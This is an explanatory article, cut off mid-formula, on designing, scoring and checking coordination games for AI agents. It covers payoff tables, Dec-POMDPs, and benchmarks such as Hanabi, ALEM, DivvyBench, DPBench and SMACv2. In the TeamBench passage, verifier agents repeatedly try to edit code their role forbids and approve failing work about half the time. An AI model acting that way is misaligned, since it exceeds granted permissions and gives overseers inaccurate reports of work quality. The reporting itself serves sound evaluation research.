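# Coordination Games for AI Agents: Designing, Scoring and Testing Them

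## What a coordination game is and what it is meant to measure

A coordination game is one in which each player does best by making a choice that matches or otherwise fits the choices of the others. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do. AI researchers have two or more agents play such a game and use the score to measure how well they act together. An agent here is a language model or a trained policy (a learned rule for choosing actions), together with the software that lets it observe and act.

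The smallest coordination game has two players and two options. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), A and B want to meet for dinner at one of two restaurants and do not care which. Suppose they cannot talk beforehand. In the payoff table, A picks a row, B picks a column, and each cell lists A's payoff and then B's.

| | B: Luigi's | B: Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
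| **A: Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A: Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A thinks B will go to Luigi's with probability *p*, then Luigi's is worth *p* to A and Fabio's is worth 1 − *p*. Luigi's is the better choice if *p* is above one half, and Fabio's is better if *p* is below. So A has no best choice until it forms a view of what B will do, and B has the same problem with A. They can't use the payoff table to decide, because the two restaurants are interchangeable in it, so whatever brings them together has to come from outside the payoffs.

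### Five kinds of game

Small changes to the numbers change what a game tests. The table below writes each game on one line, with A's payoff first.

| Game | Options X / Y | Both X | A plays X, B plays Y | A plays Y, B plays X | Both Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | Luigi's / Fabio's | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Assurance (stag hunt) | stag / hare | 2, 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
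| Anti-coordination | call back / wait | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Battle of the sexes | Luigi's / Fabio's | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | cooperate / defect | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, so neither has to give anything up to cooperate, but each may doubt that the other will turn up. If a share of the stag is worth 2, a hare is worth 1, and the partner turns up with probability *p*, then hunting stag yields 2*p* on average, while hunting hare always yields 1. A hunter should therefore hunt stag only if *p* is greater than one half. Two agents that both hunt hare miss the better outcome, even though each may have acted sensibly given what it expected the other to do.

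In an anti-coordination game, the players need to choose different actions. If a telephone call drops, for example, one person should ring back while the other waits. Two copies of a deterministic program with the same information will always fail at this, because they will both ring or both wait. Each player would also rather be the one who waits, which adds a small conflict. Chicken, also called Hawk-Dove, is an anti-coordination game only if a fight leaves each side worse off than backing down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints a version in which two fighters get ½ each and a player who yields to a fighter gets 0. Fighting is then the better choice whatever the other player does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. A single badly chosen payoff can therefore change what a test measures.

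In the battle of the sexes, two players prefer different restaurants, but each would rather eat together than alone. Eating together is worth 2 to the player whose favourite they choose and 1 to the other, while eating apart is worth 0 to both. If they randomise independently, in the proportions that leave neither a reason to change, each gets ⅔ on average, which is less than the 1 a player gets by eating together at the other's favourite. If they let a single coin toss choose the restaurant for both, each gets 1½ on average.

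Unlike the other games, the prisoner's dilemma is not a coordination game by the definition above, because a self-interested player does better by defecting whatever the other player does. Defecting pays 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. (The encyclopedia's table gives 0 for mutual defection, which leaves a tie, so this example uses 1.) The game tests whether a player will give up a unit of payoff for the other's benefit. Pure coordination and the stag hunt test coordination without sacrifice, and the telephone and battle-of-the-sexes games test both. The prisoner's dilemma also involves coordination when it is repeated, since players who expect to keep meeting can sustain cooperation by reciprocating, and they then have to arrive at the same pattern of play.

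*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) sorts games more broadly, into those of common interest, mixed motives and pure conflict. There are 144 distinct two-by-two games when games are distinguished by how the players rank the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cautions that common interest requires identical preferences over outcomes, not just symmetric ones. For example, two agents that each want a prize only one can win have symmetric preferences but no common interest.

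### Ability and inclination

An agent may fail to coordinate because it cannot work out which action fits with what the others do, or because it does not act for the group even when it can. A common-interest game does not reliably rule out the second cause, though designers often choose one for that purpose because nobody gains by holding back. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model exchange information, at no loss to the sender, under instructions to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the attainable output, but 95 per cent when the software answered requests on the agents' behalf, so the model could find and use information but did not reliably pass it on.

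Other recent work measures inclination separately from ability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) places cooperativeness on a scale from −3, extreme refusal to work with others, to +3, extreme over-cooperation, and an agent can give wrong answers at either end. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (2026) uses paired prompts about civic disputes to separate whether a model can help people cooperate, whether it still does so under pressure, and whether it simply refuses. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) warns that anyone who certifies agents on capability benchmarks will miss whether they cooperate. Designers of a coordination game should therefore state in advance whether it is meant to measure ability or inclination. Most games in this field are meant to measure ability.

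### Equilibrium, convention and focal point

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. The prisoner's dilemma above has one, mutual defection. The restaurant game has one at each restaurant, and having several makes it difficult. In a two-player contest such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, so a designer can perfect an agent without knowing whom it will play. There is no such guarantee when players' interests coincide, because an agent that plays its part in one equilibrium, however good, gets nothing if its partner plays its part in another.

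Groups usually solve recurring coordination problems through conventions, which the philosopher David Lewis analysed in 1969 as arbitrary, self-perpetuating solutions. Driving on the right is the standard example. Everyone has reason to do it as long as everyone else does, and driving on the left would work just as well. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* includes a small experiment on how conventions clash. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, by now a very old model, on the American rule of pulling right for emergency vehicles and another on a leftward rule attributed to India. Unmodified models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, and the fine-tuned pair failed in 31 of 40. The researchers created the clash deliberately, so the results do not show how often such failures arise in practice, but they do show that two agents can each follow a workable rule and still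 fail to coordinate.

Without a convention, players can look for a focal point, an option that stands out to both. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) described the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, and tested it on what he called an unscientific sample of respondents. When people had to name heads or tails and won only by matching, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. Two people picked at random from that group would match about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they had tossed coins. When people had to tick the same one of sixteen squares, 24 of 41 ticked the upper left. A random pair from that group would have at least a one-in-three chance of matching, compared with one in sixteen for blind guessing. When people had to meet a stranger in New York with no place arranged, more than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

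Those answers depended on who was asked. In a 2005 interview with Steelman (*Thomas Schelling*), Schelling explained that many respondents were students in New England, who met their dates under the station clock because all the trains went there. Later students, he said, "almost never give that response". Success in such a game therefore measures shared background as well as reasoning, and the same applies to language models trained on similar text.

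### The formal model

Games with many moves need a fuller description than a payoff table. The standard one is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first appeared in 2000) defined it. In a Dec-POMDP, the world is in some state that the agents may not fully see. At each step, every agent picks an action using only what it has observed so far. The actions together move the world to a new state, perhaps with some randomness. The whole group then receives one reward, and each agent receives its own new observation.

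Hanabi, a cooperative card game, fits this description closely. Players build five coloured sequences, each from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own, and uses tokens from a limited stock to give hints about colour or number. The players lose one of their three shared lives for each wrong card played.

In symbols, a Dec-POMDP is a tuple ⟨*I*, *S*, {*Aᵢ*}, *T*, *R*, {*Ωᵢ*}, *O*, *h*, *b*⁰⟩.

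| Symbol | Meaning | In two-player Hanabi |
|---|---|---|
| *I* | the agents | the two players |
| *S* | the possible states | both hands, the deck, the stacks, hints, tokens and lives |
| *Aᵢ* | the actions open to agent *i* | play, discard or hint (wait, on the partner's turn) |
| *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) | probability that joint action *a* in state *s* leads to *s*′ | the effect of the move and the card drawn next |
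| *R*(*s*, *a*) | the shared reward | one point for each card correctly placed |
| *Ωᵢ* | what agent *i* can observe | everything on the table except its own cards and the deck |
| *O*(*a*, *s*′, *o*) | probability of joint observation *o* after *a* leads to *s*′ | what each player sees after a move |
| *h* | the number of steps | the length of the game |
| *b*⁰ | the probabilities of the starting states | the shuffle |

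A policy *πᵢ* maps agent *i*'s own history of observations to an action. A joint policy *π* is a tuple with one policy per agent, and its value is the expected total reward:

*V*(*π*) = E[ *R*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + *R*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + … + *R*(*s*ₕ₋₁, *a*ₕ₋₁) ]

This form, with its horizon and starting distribution, follows *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011). Researchers still use the same core. For example, *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) states it with an unlimited horizon and discounted rewards. The model has no separate channel for sharing information, so a designer who wants messages defines them as actions that other agents observe.

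Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best joint policy for two or more agents over a finite horizon is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so no method can solve every case in polynomial time. Polynomial-time methods do exist for a single agent that sees the full state. The hardness result concerns the worst case, so a particular game may be easy.

The model covers only common-interest games because all agents share the reward *R*. The stag hunt and the battle of the sexes need a separate reward *Rᵢ* for each agent. The model also assumes that a single planner writes every agent's policy before play begins. In this model, the restaurant game has one state, one step and two joint policies of value 1, and the planner picks one of them. Agents that meet as strangers have no planner to make that choice, so they have to settle on the same joint policy themselves.

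### From Schelling's questions to language models

For decades, machine-learning research on games tended to study competitive ones such as backgammon, chess, Go and poker. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* estimated that work on conflicting interests received 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers, compared with 2 per cent in economics. It also reported that by 2020 the field was turning towards common-interest games such as Hanabi and Overcooked. In Overcooked-AI, an adaptation of a video game, two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, then plate and deliver the soup. It became a standard test, although some of its kitchens require less coordination than they appear to.

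Experiments with Hanabi exposed the gap between self-play and cross-play scores. Self-play tests an agent with copies of itself or with the partners it was developed with, while cross-play pairs it with agents developed independently. *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) used both to test the Simplified Action Decoder, an agent trained by repeated play with rewards. It averaged 23.7 points with a copy of itself, but 11.3 and 8.0 with two unfamiliar partners. GPT-4-turbo, a language model with no training on the game, averaged 13.7 with a copy of itself, and 15.0 and 12.0 with the same two partners. Each average comes from three games, enough to show that the trained agent did much worse with unfamiliar partners but too few to interpret the differences among GPT-4-turbo's scores.

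The comparison comes from the LLM-Coordination benchmark, which Agashe and colleagues published in April 2025. Its results are now historical, since the models it tested date from 2024 or earlier. In one part, language models played four games: Hanabi, Overcooked-AI, and two pursuit games in a maze, Collab Capture and Collab Escape. In the other, they answered 198 multiple-choice questions about 66 situations from those games. Each situation had one question about the surroundings, one about the partner's intentions or needs, and one about the best next move.

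The main finding was that the models did well when the next step depended on the state of the world and badly when it depended on the partner's beliefs. In Overcooked, GPT-4-turbo beat the trained agents in three of five kitchens but clearly trailed them in the other two. In Hanabi, it scored 13.3, against about 24 for trained agents. It correctly answered more than 80 per cent of the questions about the surroundings, but no model reached 40 per cent on questions about the best joint move.

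The same experiments show that a score never depends on the model alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model plus a harness, the code that builds its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its state. GPT-4-turbo scored its 13.3 points in Hanabi with a harness that made it first interpret its partner's move and then check its own. It scored 10.3 without the interpreting step and 4.3 without either step.

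Language models have since improved at Hanabi. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 of them, up to the reasoning models of 2025. The best averaged roughly 15 to 18 points, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced human players. In cross-play, a mixed team scored between what its stronger and weaker members each scored with copies of themselves, with none of the collapse seen in trained agents.

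### The working parts of an evaluation

An evaluation of this kind has five parts: a game, partners, a scoring rule, checks, and an interpretation. The Hanabi study by Ramesh and colleagues shows how much the results depend on each. Teams of two to five players played ten fixed shuffles at each team size, so every model faced the same cards. In the main results, each team consisted of separate instances of one model. A team that lost its last life kept the points it had. Scoring such games as zero would have lowered the averages of reckless teams most.

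Researchers use checks to find out whether a score reflects coordination or something else, such as the prompt, the software or luck. These checks matter because the same model can score very differently in different tests. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 6 points in two-player Hanabi in an earlier benchmark, SPIN-Bench, but Ramesh and colleagues got an average of 14.2 from it with a simple prompt. Interpretation then means deciding how far the result applies. The 14.2 average supports a claim about DeepSeek-R1 playing Hanabi with copies of itself in that harness. A claim that it works well with strangers, or outside card games, would need further evidence.

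## Building the game: information, timing, roles and difficulty

The game is the first of an evaluation's five parts. Its designer decides who knows what, how precisely agents must time their actions, how many agents must take part, whether their roles are fixed, what they give up to send messages, how they share rewards and how long play lasts. Each choice places a different demand on the agents and can distort the measurement in a different way.

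### Who knows what

When agents hold different pieces of information, they have to find out who knows what, ask for it and put the answers together. In *CRAFT* (2026), three agents each see a different 2D view of a 3D structure and tell a fourth how to build it. *Silo-Bench* (2026) splits the data for one calculation among several agents. The agents found sensible patterns for passing messages but often failed to combine what they had exchanged into a correct answer, and they did worse as tasks became more complex and teams grew.

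Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, measured how this demand affects success on 18 customer-service tasks. They changed who held the information and tools but not the tasks or the test for success. Four OpenAI models succeeded 83 per cent of the time on average when they held all the tools themselves, and 74 per cent when they had to go through one assistant that held them all. The average fell to 45 per cent when six specialists each held some of the tools and did not announce which. Between the one-assistant and six-specialist versions, GPT-5.2's success rate fell by 63 percentage points, while that of the newest model, GPT-5.6-sol, fell by only 11, which is within the margin of error. The six-specialist version distinguished five of the six pairs of models, and the other versions distinguished none.

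The agent may not be responsible for the whole drop. Language models also played the specialists, and they never referred the agent to a colleague, so asking the wrong specialist gave it no lead to the right one. In 72 of the 118 failures, the agent approached the right specialist and still lacked a fact it needed. The data do not show whether the agent asked badly or the specialist answered badly. When a game uses private information, an agent's score depends partly on whoever holds that information.

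### Timing and numbers

Agents that act at the same time have to predict each other's moves or agree on them beforehand, while agents that take turns can react. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested this with the dining philosophers, a classic computing puzzle. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at once, nobody can eat, which is called deadlock. With five philosophers acting simultaneously, copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90 per cent of episodes. When they took turns, none of the 30 episodes ended in deadlock.

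Simultaneous play can also reward erratic agents. A program that chose legal actions at random deadlocked in 13 per cent of episodes, less often than any of the five language models, although GPT-5.2's rate of 25 per cent was not clearly different. The random program was worse than three of the models at feeding the philosophers, so the ranking depends on whether the designer scores deadlock or feeding.

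Adding agents can make a game harder or easier. If a task needs everyone and each agent independently arrives on time with probability 0.8, two agents succeed 64 per cent of the time and three succeed 51 per cent. In the dining philosophers game, however, going from five philosophers to ten cut Gemini's deadlock rate from 90 to 10 per cent. This is probably because a deadlock requires every philosopher to hold exactly one fork at the same time, which is less likely with ten than with five.

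### Roles and messages

Fixed roles divide the work in advance, so the game tests whether agents pass on what the others need. With flexible roles, the game also tests how agents divide the work. Designers often assign roles only in the prompt, which an agent can ignore. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave software tasks to a planner that read the requirements, an executor that edited the files and a verifier that approved the result. It compared roles set only by prompt with roles enforced by the operating system's permissions. The pass rates did not differ detectably, so they did not reveal whether agents kept to their roles. Verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times when only a prompt told them not to, compared with 72 times under enforcement.

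Enforcing roles also means that one weak role can hold back the team. When verifiers judged work that failed the automatic tests, they approved it 49 per cent of the time. Teams scored 15.7 points higher than a single agent with full access on the fifth of tasks that were hardest for that agent, but about 7 to 10 points lower on the easiest three-fifths. A designer who wants to see the benefit of teamwork therefore needs tasks that are hard for one agent.

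Messages let agents settle a plan before they act, so the game tests whether they can agree on a plan and keep to it. A designer can limit the number of messages, their length or the turns they use up. In the philosophers' game, one round of messages before each move left Gemini's deadlock rate almost unchanged at 87 per cent, while three rounds brought it to zero in 20 episodes. In a single round everyone speaks at once, so the stated plans can clash just as the actions would. Further rounds let the agents revise their plans. Testing only one round might therefore have led an experimenter to conclude that communication doesn't help.

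### Rewards and length of play

A shared reward removes the motive to hold back, whereas individual rewards can set agents against each other. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in GovSim, an existing game in which each agent harvests privately from a shared resource and gains what it takes. The resource regrows unless the group takes too much. Under three prompting methods that had agents predict the others' behaviour, the resource lasted for only 16 to 47 per cent of the 12 rounds on average. Expecting the others to harvest gave each agent a reason to harvest first. A low score in such a game may reflect a lack of restraint as much as poor skill.

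Trained agents learn from the reward, but a language model that hasn't been trained on the game follows the goal in its prompt, so the prompt has to match the scoring rule. When Hasan and BusiReddyGari listed the actions without stating the goal, Gemini deadlocked in every episode.

Short games test whether agents coordinate straight away, because longer ones give them time to recover from a first clash. How tight a time limit is depends on the task. In DivvyBench, a game that Yuan and colleagues built, two agents have ten steps to collect eight targets. They need at least four steps if they must divide the targets, which leaves six to spare, but eight if they must collect each target together, which leaves only two. A time limit can also make different failures hard to tell apart. In the philosophers' game, running out of time counts as deadlock, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a 60 per cent deadlock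 rate in the turn-taking version, where it waited too often.

### ALEM, a worked case

Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues combined most of these demands in ALEM, a survival game they published in June 2026 and revised in November (*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*). It extends Craftax, a single-player game of gathering, crafting and fighting. Three agents try to stay alive and descend through nine levels. Each agent sees its own surroundings and its teammates' positions and health. With each action, it can broadcast a message of up to 400 characters and write itself a private note. Play ends when all three agents die or after 10,000 steps.

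Some tasks call for joint action, in one of two forms:

- **Simultaneous tasks** require agents to stand on different sides of the same target and act on it in the same step.
- **Handover tasks** let one agent start and require another to finish within a set number of steps.

A simultaneous task can be hard or soft. A hard task fails if too few agents take part, while a soft task can be attempted by one agent but gives a bonus for joint action. These labels are separate from the Easy, Medium and Hard settings of the whole game. In one opening scene, for example, three agents must act together to cut down a tree to the north-east, while one agent can cut down another nearby, with a bonus if two do it together.

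The program procedurally generates a new map for every episode, including which trees, ores, creatures and building sites need coordination. Agents cannot memorise that a particular tree needs three agents, so they have to read the requirement each time. They may still know the underlying rules of Craftax from their training data.

A single number, α, sets how hard the joint tasks are to carry out but doesn't change how many there are. The table shows its main effects.

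| What α changes | Formula | Easy (α = 0.3) | Medium (α = 0.6) | Hard (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a non-specialist succeeds | 1 − α | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a lone attempt at a soft task fails | α | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Shortest handover window, in steps | max(3, ⌈12(1 − α)⌉) | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Longest handover window, in steps | max(6, ⌈24(1 − α)⌉) | 17 | 10 | 6 |

The first row covers the forager, miner and warrior roles. A miner always succeeds at crafting a pickaxe, while a warrior succeeds with probability 1 − α, which is 0.7 on Easy and 0.1 on Hard. The warrior therefore needs 1/(1 − α) attempts on average, or about 1.4 on Easy and 10 on Hard. It may as well make its own pickaxe on Easy, but it usually does better to ask the miner on Hard. However, if a failed attempt uses up only a turn, the warrior has an 88 per cent chance of success within 20 tries even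 on Hard. In a game that can last thousands of steps, agents can therefore succeed by retrying instead of coordinating.

### What ALEM found

Tessera and colleagues tested 13 language models, each in a team of three copies with no training on the game. They ran 10 episodes at each difficulty for the GPT and Gemini models and 20 for the open-weight models. A team earns each achievement once, whichever agent reaches it, so one agent could earn much of the base score while its teammates did little. This is a good reason to score coordination separately. Base tasks are worth up to 217 points and coordination tasks up to 159. The table gives each score on Hard as a percentage of its maximum.

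| Team on Hard | Base tasks | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no messages | 11.6 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no private notes | 13.6 | 13.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, less reasoning | 10.3 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no messages | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no private notes | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 4.6 | 5.5 |

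GPT-5.4 came close to Gemini on base tasks but earned about a quarter of Gemini's coordination score, so an agent can evidently play the game well without coordinating well. Removing messages hurt coordination scores most and base scores much less. The agents used messages mainly to announce plans and give instructions, and fewer than 2 per cent of messages contained a question. Removing the private notes lowered Gemini's average coordination score but hardly affected Gemma's. Gemini tended to use its notes to plan its next turns, while Gemma mostly restated its current situation.

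Among the joint tasks, handovers were easier than simultaneous tasks because their timing was less strict. On hard simultaneous tasks, Gemini earned 18 per cent of the available reward and the next-best models earned 9 per cent. Construction, in which agents gather materials, meet at a site and build together, was harder still. Gemini earned 7 per cent, and no other language model earned more than 2 per cent.

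For comparison, the researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning for a billion steps. Gemini, with no training on the game, came close to the trained agents' performance on Hard and beat them on construction, where they earned nothing. The trained agents' scores are not an upper limit, because when the researchers extended the strongest method to three billion steps, its coordination score was still rising and its total was still far below the maximum.

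The researchers also ran a small human pilot, in which three of them shared a keyboard and talked freely. In the Easy session, all three players died after 478 steps. The team stopped the Hard session after 455 steps, with everyone alive. The players reached the second dungeon floor in both sessions. The pilot cannot serve as a human standard because it covered only two sessions in one world, and the players had built the game.

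Mixing models in a team had little effect on the total score. A team of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.1 percentage points below the average of the three single-model teams, and a team of three different Gemma models scored 0.1 points above the equivalent average. The November revision separates the two kinds of reward and reports that mixing models improved base progress but lowered coordination, so the total can stay about the same even when coordination falls.

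How much the designer explains also affects scores. On Hard, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.7 per cent for coordination when its prompt included a full survival guide but no coordination rules, and 8.8 per cent once the researchers added those rules and marked which visible targets needed joint action. ALEM's standard scores include this help, so they show how well agents carry out coordination that the game points out to them. They are much weaker evidence of whether agents would discover the need for it themselves.

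Gemma earned 12.8 per cent of the base reward when it played alone, 11.4 with teammates, 10.1 once roles were added and 7.3 in the full game on Hard, where the joint tasks were explained. Tessera and colleagues take the overall fall as a sign that the multi-agent structure adds difficulty. But Gemma also scored 10.1 in the full game when the joint tasks were not explained, so the last drop may come from agents spending their time on those tasks. The margins of error are too wide to settle it.

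### When the difficulty setting makes no difference

The trained agents did worse as α rose, but most language models did not. Their average total stayed near 6 per cent on Easy, Medium and Hard. Most of the models got no further than basic achievements at any setting, and a team that rarely completes joint tasks on Easy can't do much worse when those tasks become harder, so the steady scores don't show robustness. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got further, showed a clearer decline on the more advanced achievements.

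The total score also understates the effect of α, because base tasks supply 58 per cent of the available points and α mainly affects the rest. So for most of these models, moving between Easy, Medium and Hard changes the rules but not how difficult the game is in practice. A designer can check for this by plotting the coordination score alone against α. If the score stays near zero throughout, the game needs easier tasks, such as ones for two agents with long handover windows and clear cues. Lowering α to zero would not be enough, since hard tasks would still fail without the required number of agents.

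### Small games and rich worlds

Small games can make failures easier to explain. *AsymPuzl* (2025), a puzzle that no agent has enough information to solve alone, is minimal for this reason. Yuan and colleagues designed DivvyBench by reducing household and cooking games to the single decision of which target to choose. They argue that a team in a full simulator may do badly either because it failed to coordinate or because the scene overwhelmed it.

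DivvyBench is a small game in which two agents act simultaneously, cannot send messages and must collect every target to succeed. With a standard prompt, copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B succeeded in 97 per cent of episodes when both had to choose the same target, but in only 41 per cent when they had to choose different ones. Because the copies were alike, they tended to make the same choice, which helped in the first case and hurt in the second.

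The game is also simple enough for exact calculation. Suppose two identical agents choose independently and nothing tells them apart. They do best by spreading their choices evenly, which gives them a 7/8 chance of avoiding a collision over eight targets. If they succeed, six targets remain, then four, then two. Their chance of finishing in the minimum four steps is at most

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27.

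No model, however capable, can beat that limit without something to break the symmetry. A label alone is not enough. With randomness in the model's output switched off, a pair of agents called Leader and Follower still never completed an episode of the dividing task. When a new prompt told each agent to work out a division of the targets and take the part its role implied, success rose to 99 per cent. That result pinpoints the missing step, but it also leaves the game with almost no room to measure further progress.

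Rich worlds leave agents plenty of room to improve, and they test whether agents can coordinate while handling other demands. An agent in ALEM has to notice an opportunity, decide whether it is worth the trip, stay alive on the way and arrive in time. Tessera and colleagues argue that Overcooked and Hanabi isolate useful kinds of coordination but are short and specific to one task. However, rich worlds are expensive to run and their results are harder to interpret. Running 20 episodes at one difficulty took 10 to 30 hours on three data-centre graphics processors for each open-weight model, and the cost of commercial models limited those tests to 10 episodes. GPT-5.4's low coordination score could come from poor timing, poor navigation or a preference for working alone. A designer could test each explanation in small games, then return to ALEM to see whether fixing the fault raises the score.

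## Checking that a game really requires coordination

A team can score well in a cooperative game even if its members ignore one another. Suppose two cooks share a kitchen where each can reach the onions, the pot and the serving hatch. If each makes and delivers ten soups alone, the team scores twenty, but the cooks have only coordinated to avoid bumping into each other. A game can also be so predictable that each agent can repeat a routine from training without watching the others. The routines fit together because the agents learned them together. The same problem affects tests of language models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) warns that researchers often test teams of models on benchmarks designed for a single agent, where more computing power can raise the score without any coordination.

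### Winning battles by rote

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) was for years perhaps the most popular test of agents trained to cooperate. It has 14 battle maps from the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, sees part of the battlefield and fights beside its teammates against an army run by the game's software. By 2022, the best methods won nearly every battle on most maps, which looked like good teamwork under limited information.

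In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) checked whether a game required coordination by training agents that saw only a clock and their own ID number. These agents could not react to anything, so they could learn only what to do at each step. On some maps they won as often as agents with normal sight, and on several others they still won often. They failed to learn a good policy on only four maps.

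This was possible because each map always had the same armies and starting positions. If nothing in a game is left to chance, fixing every agent's routine makes the whole battle predictable, and some list of actions for each agent will work as well as any other plan. Limited sight then makes no difference, because agents don't need to see what they can already predict.

Hiding information is therefore not enough to make a game require coordination. Ellis and colleagues ask for "meaningful partial observability", which means that one agent must see something that matters to another agent's choice but that the other agent doesn't know and can't infer from its own observations. SMAC rarely met this condition, because units started close together and could see further than they could shoot.

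The redesigned game, SMACv2, draws unit types and starting positions at random and gives each type of unit its true sight and attack range. Clock-only agents could not learn a good policy on any of its maps. A harder version can also hide each enemy from every agent except the first to see it. At first this hardly affected scores, probably because the software gave each agent a list of its legal actions. An agent could favour attacking and rely on the list to exclude targets it could not hit. Hiding enemies made a large difference only after the researchers removed the list and set six agents against five enemies.

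### Agents that see nothing

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, removed the clock as well. In their Prediction Game, four agents each choose an action and guess what the others will choose, and the team earns points for correct guesses. Agents that could see their two neighbours' previous actions scored 9.6 without memory and 10.0 with it. Blind agents still scored 8.9 to 9.2, because in training all four had settled into habits the others could predict without looking. When the researchers replaced two of the four with partners that cycled through the actions on a schedule, scores for every type of agent fell to between 4.0 and 4.8.

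The researchers then trained new agents alongside cycling partners that started each episode at a random point in their cycle. Agents with memory learned to follow the cycles, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The same kinds of network could therefore learn to watch their partners, but the original game had barely rewarded doing so.

### Mutual information

Researchers can measure how closely two agents' behaviour is linked with mutual information, which is the average amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two quantities *X* and *Y*, it is

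*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / ( *p*(*x*) *p*(*y*) ) ]

The sum runs over every pair of values. The fraction compares how often a pair occurs with how often it would occur if *X* and *Y* were independent. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits.

Take two agents that each choose 0 or 1. The table gives the probability of each pair of choices.

| Behaviour | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | Mutual information |
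|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coin tosses | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | 4 × ¼ × log₂(¼ ÷ ¼) = 0 bits |
| Always the same, at random | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 2 × ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit |
| Always different, at random | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 2 × ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit |
| Both always choose 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1) = 0 bits |

If two agents each choose between two actions equally often, their actions have one bit of mutual information when they always match, and also when they always clash. A high value therefore shows that the actions are linked, but not that the link helps the team. Agents that have agreed to always take the same action match every time and score perfectly, but their mutual information is zero because each action is already certain.

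Two agents can also act alike because they respond to the same cue. When drivers all stop at a red light, their actions have mutual information even if the drivers never look at each other. Conditional mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*), measures how much information *X* adds about *Y* once *Z* is known. Here it is zero, because one driver's action adds nothing about another's once the colour of the light is known.

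### Four tests

*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2026) presents four tests for trained agents. The first checks whether memory helps. The researchers train one version of each agent with a network that carries information forward and another with a network that reacts only to the current observation. They repeat the training ten times and test whether the version with memory reliably scores higher. They also check that the actions of the version with memory depend on its history, beyond what its current observation explains.

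If memory doesn't help, the agents probably did not need to piece together hidden facts from earlier observations. Agents that do benefit from memory may still be ignoring one another, because memory lets an agent count steps and play back a fixed sequence of actions without a clock. A designer therefore needs to test fixed sequences separately.

The other three tests check for links between two agents, *i* and *j*. In the formulas, *Aʲₜ* is *j*'s action at step *t*, *Oʲₜ* is its observation at that step, and *τʲₜ₋₁* is its record of observations and actions through step *t* − 1.

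**Private information flow** asks whether what *i* knows helps predict *j*'s action, beyond what *j* knows:

*I*( *τⁱₜ₋₁*, *Oⁱₜ* ; *Aʲₜ* | *τʲₜ₋₁*, *Oʲₜ* )

**Same-moment coupling** asks whether the two agents' actions at one step are linked more closely than their current observations explain:

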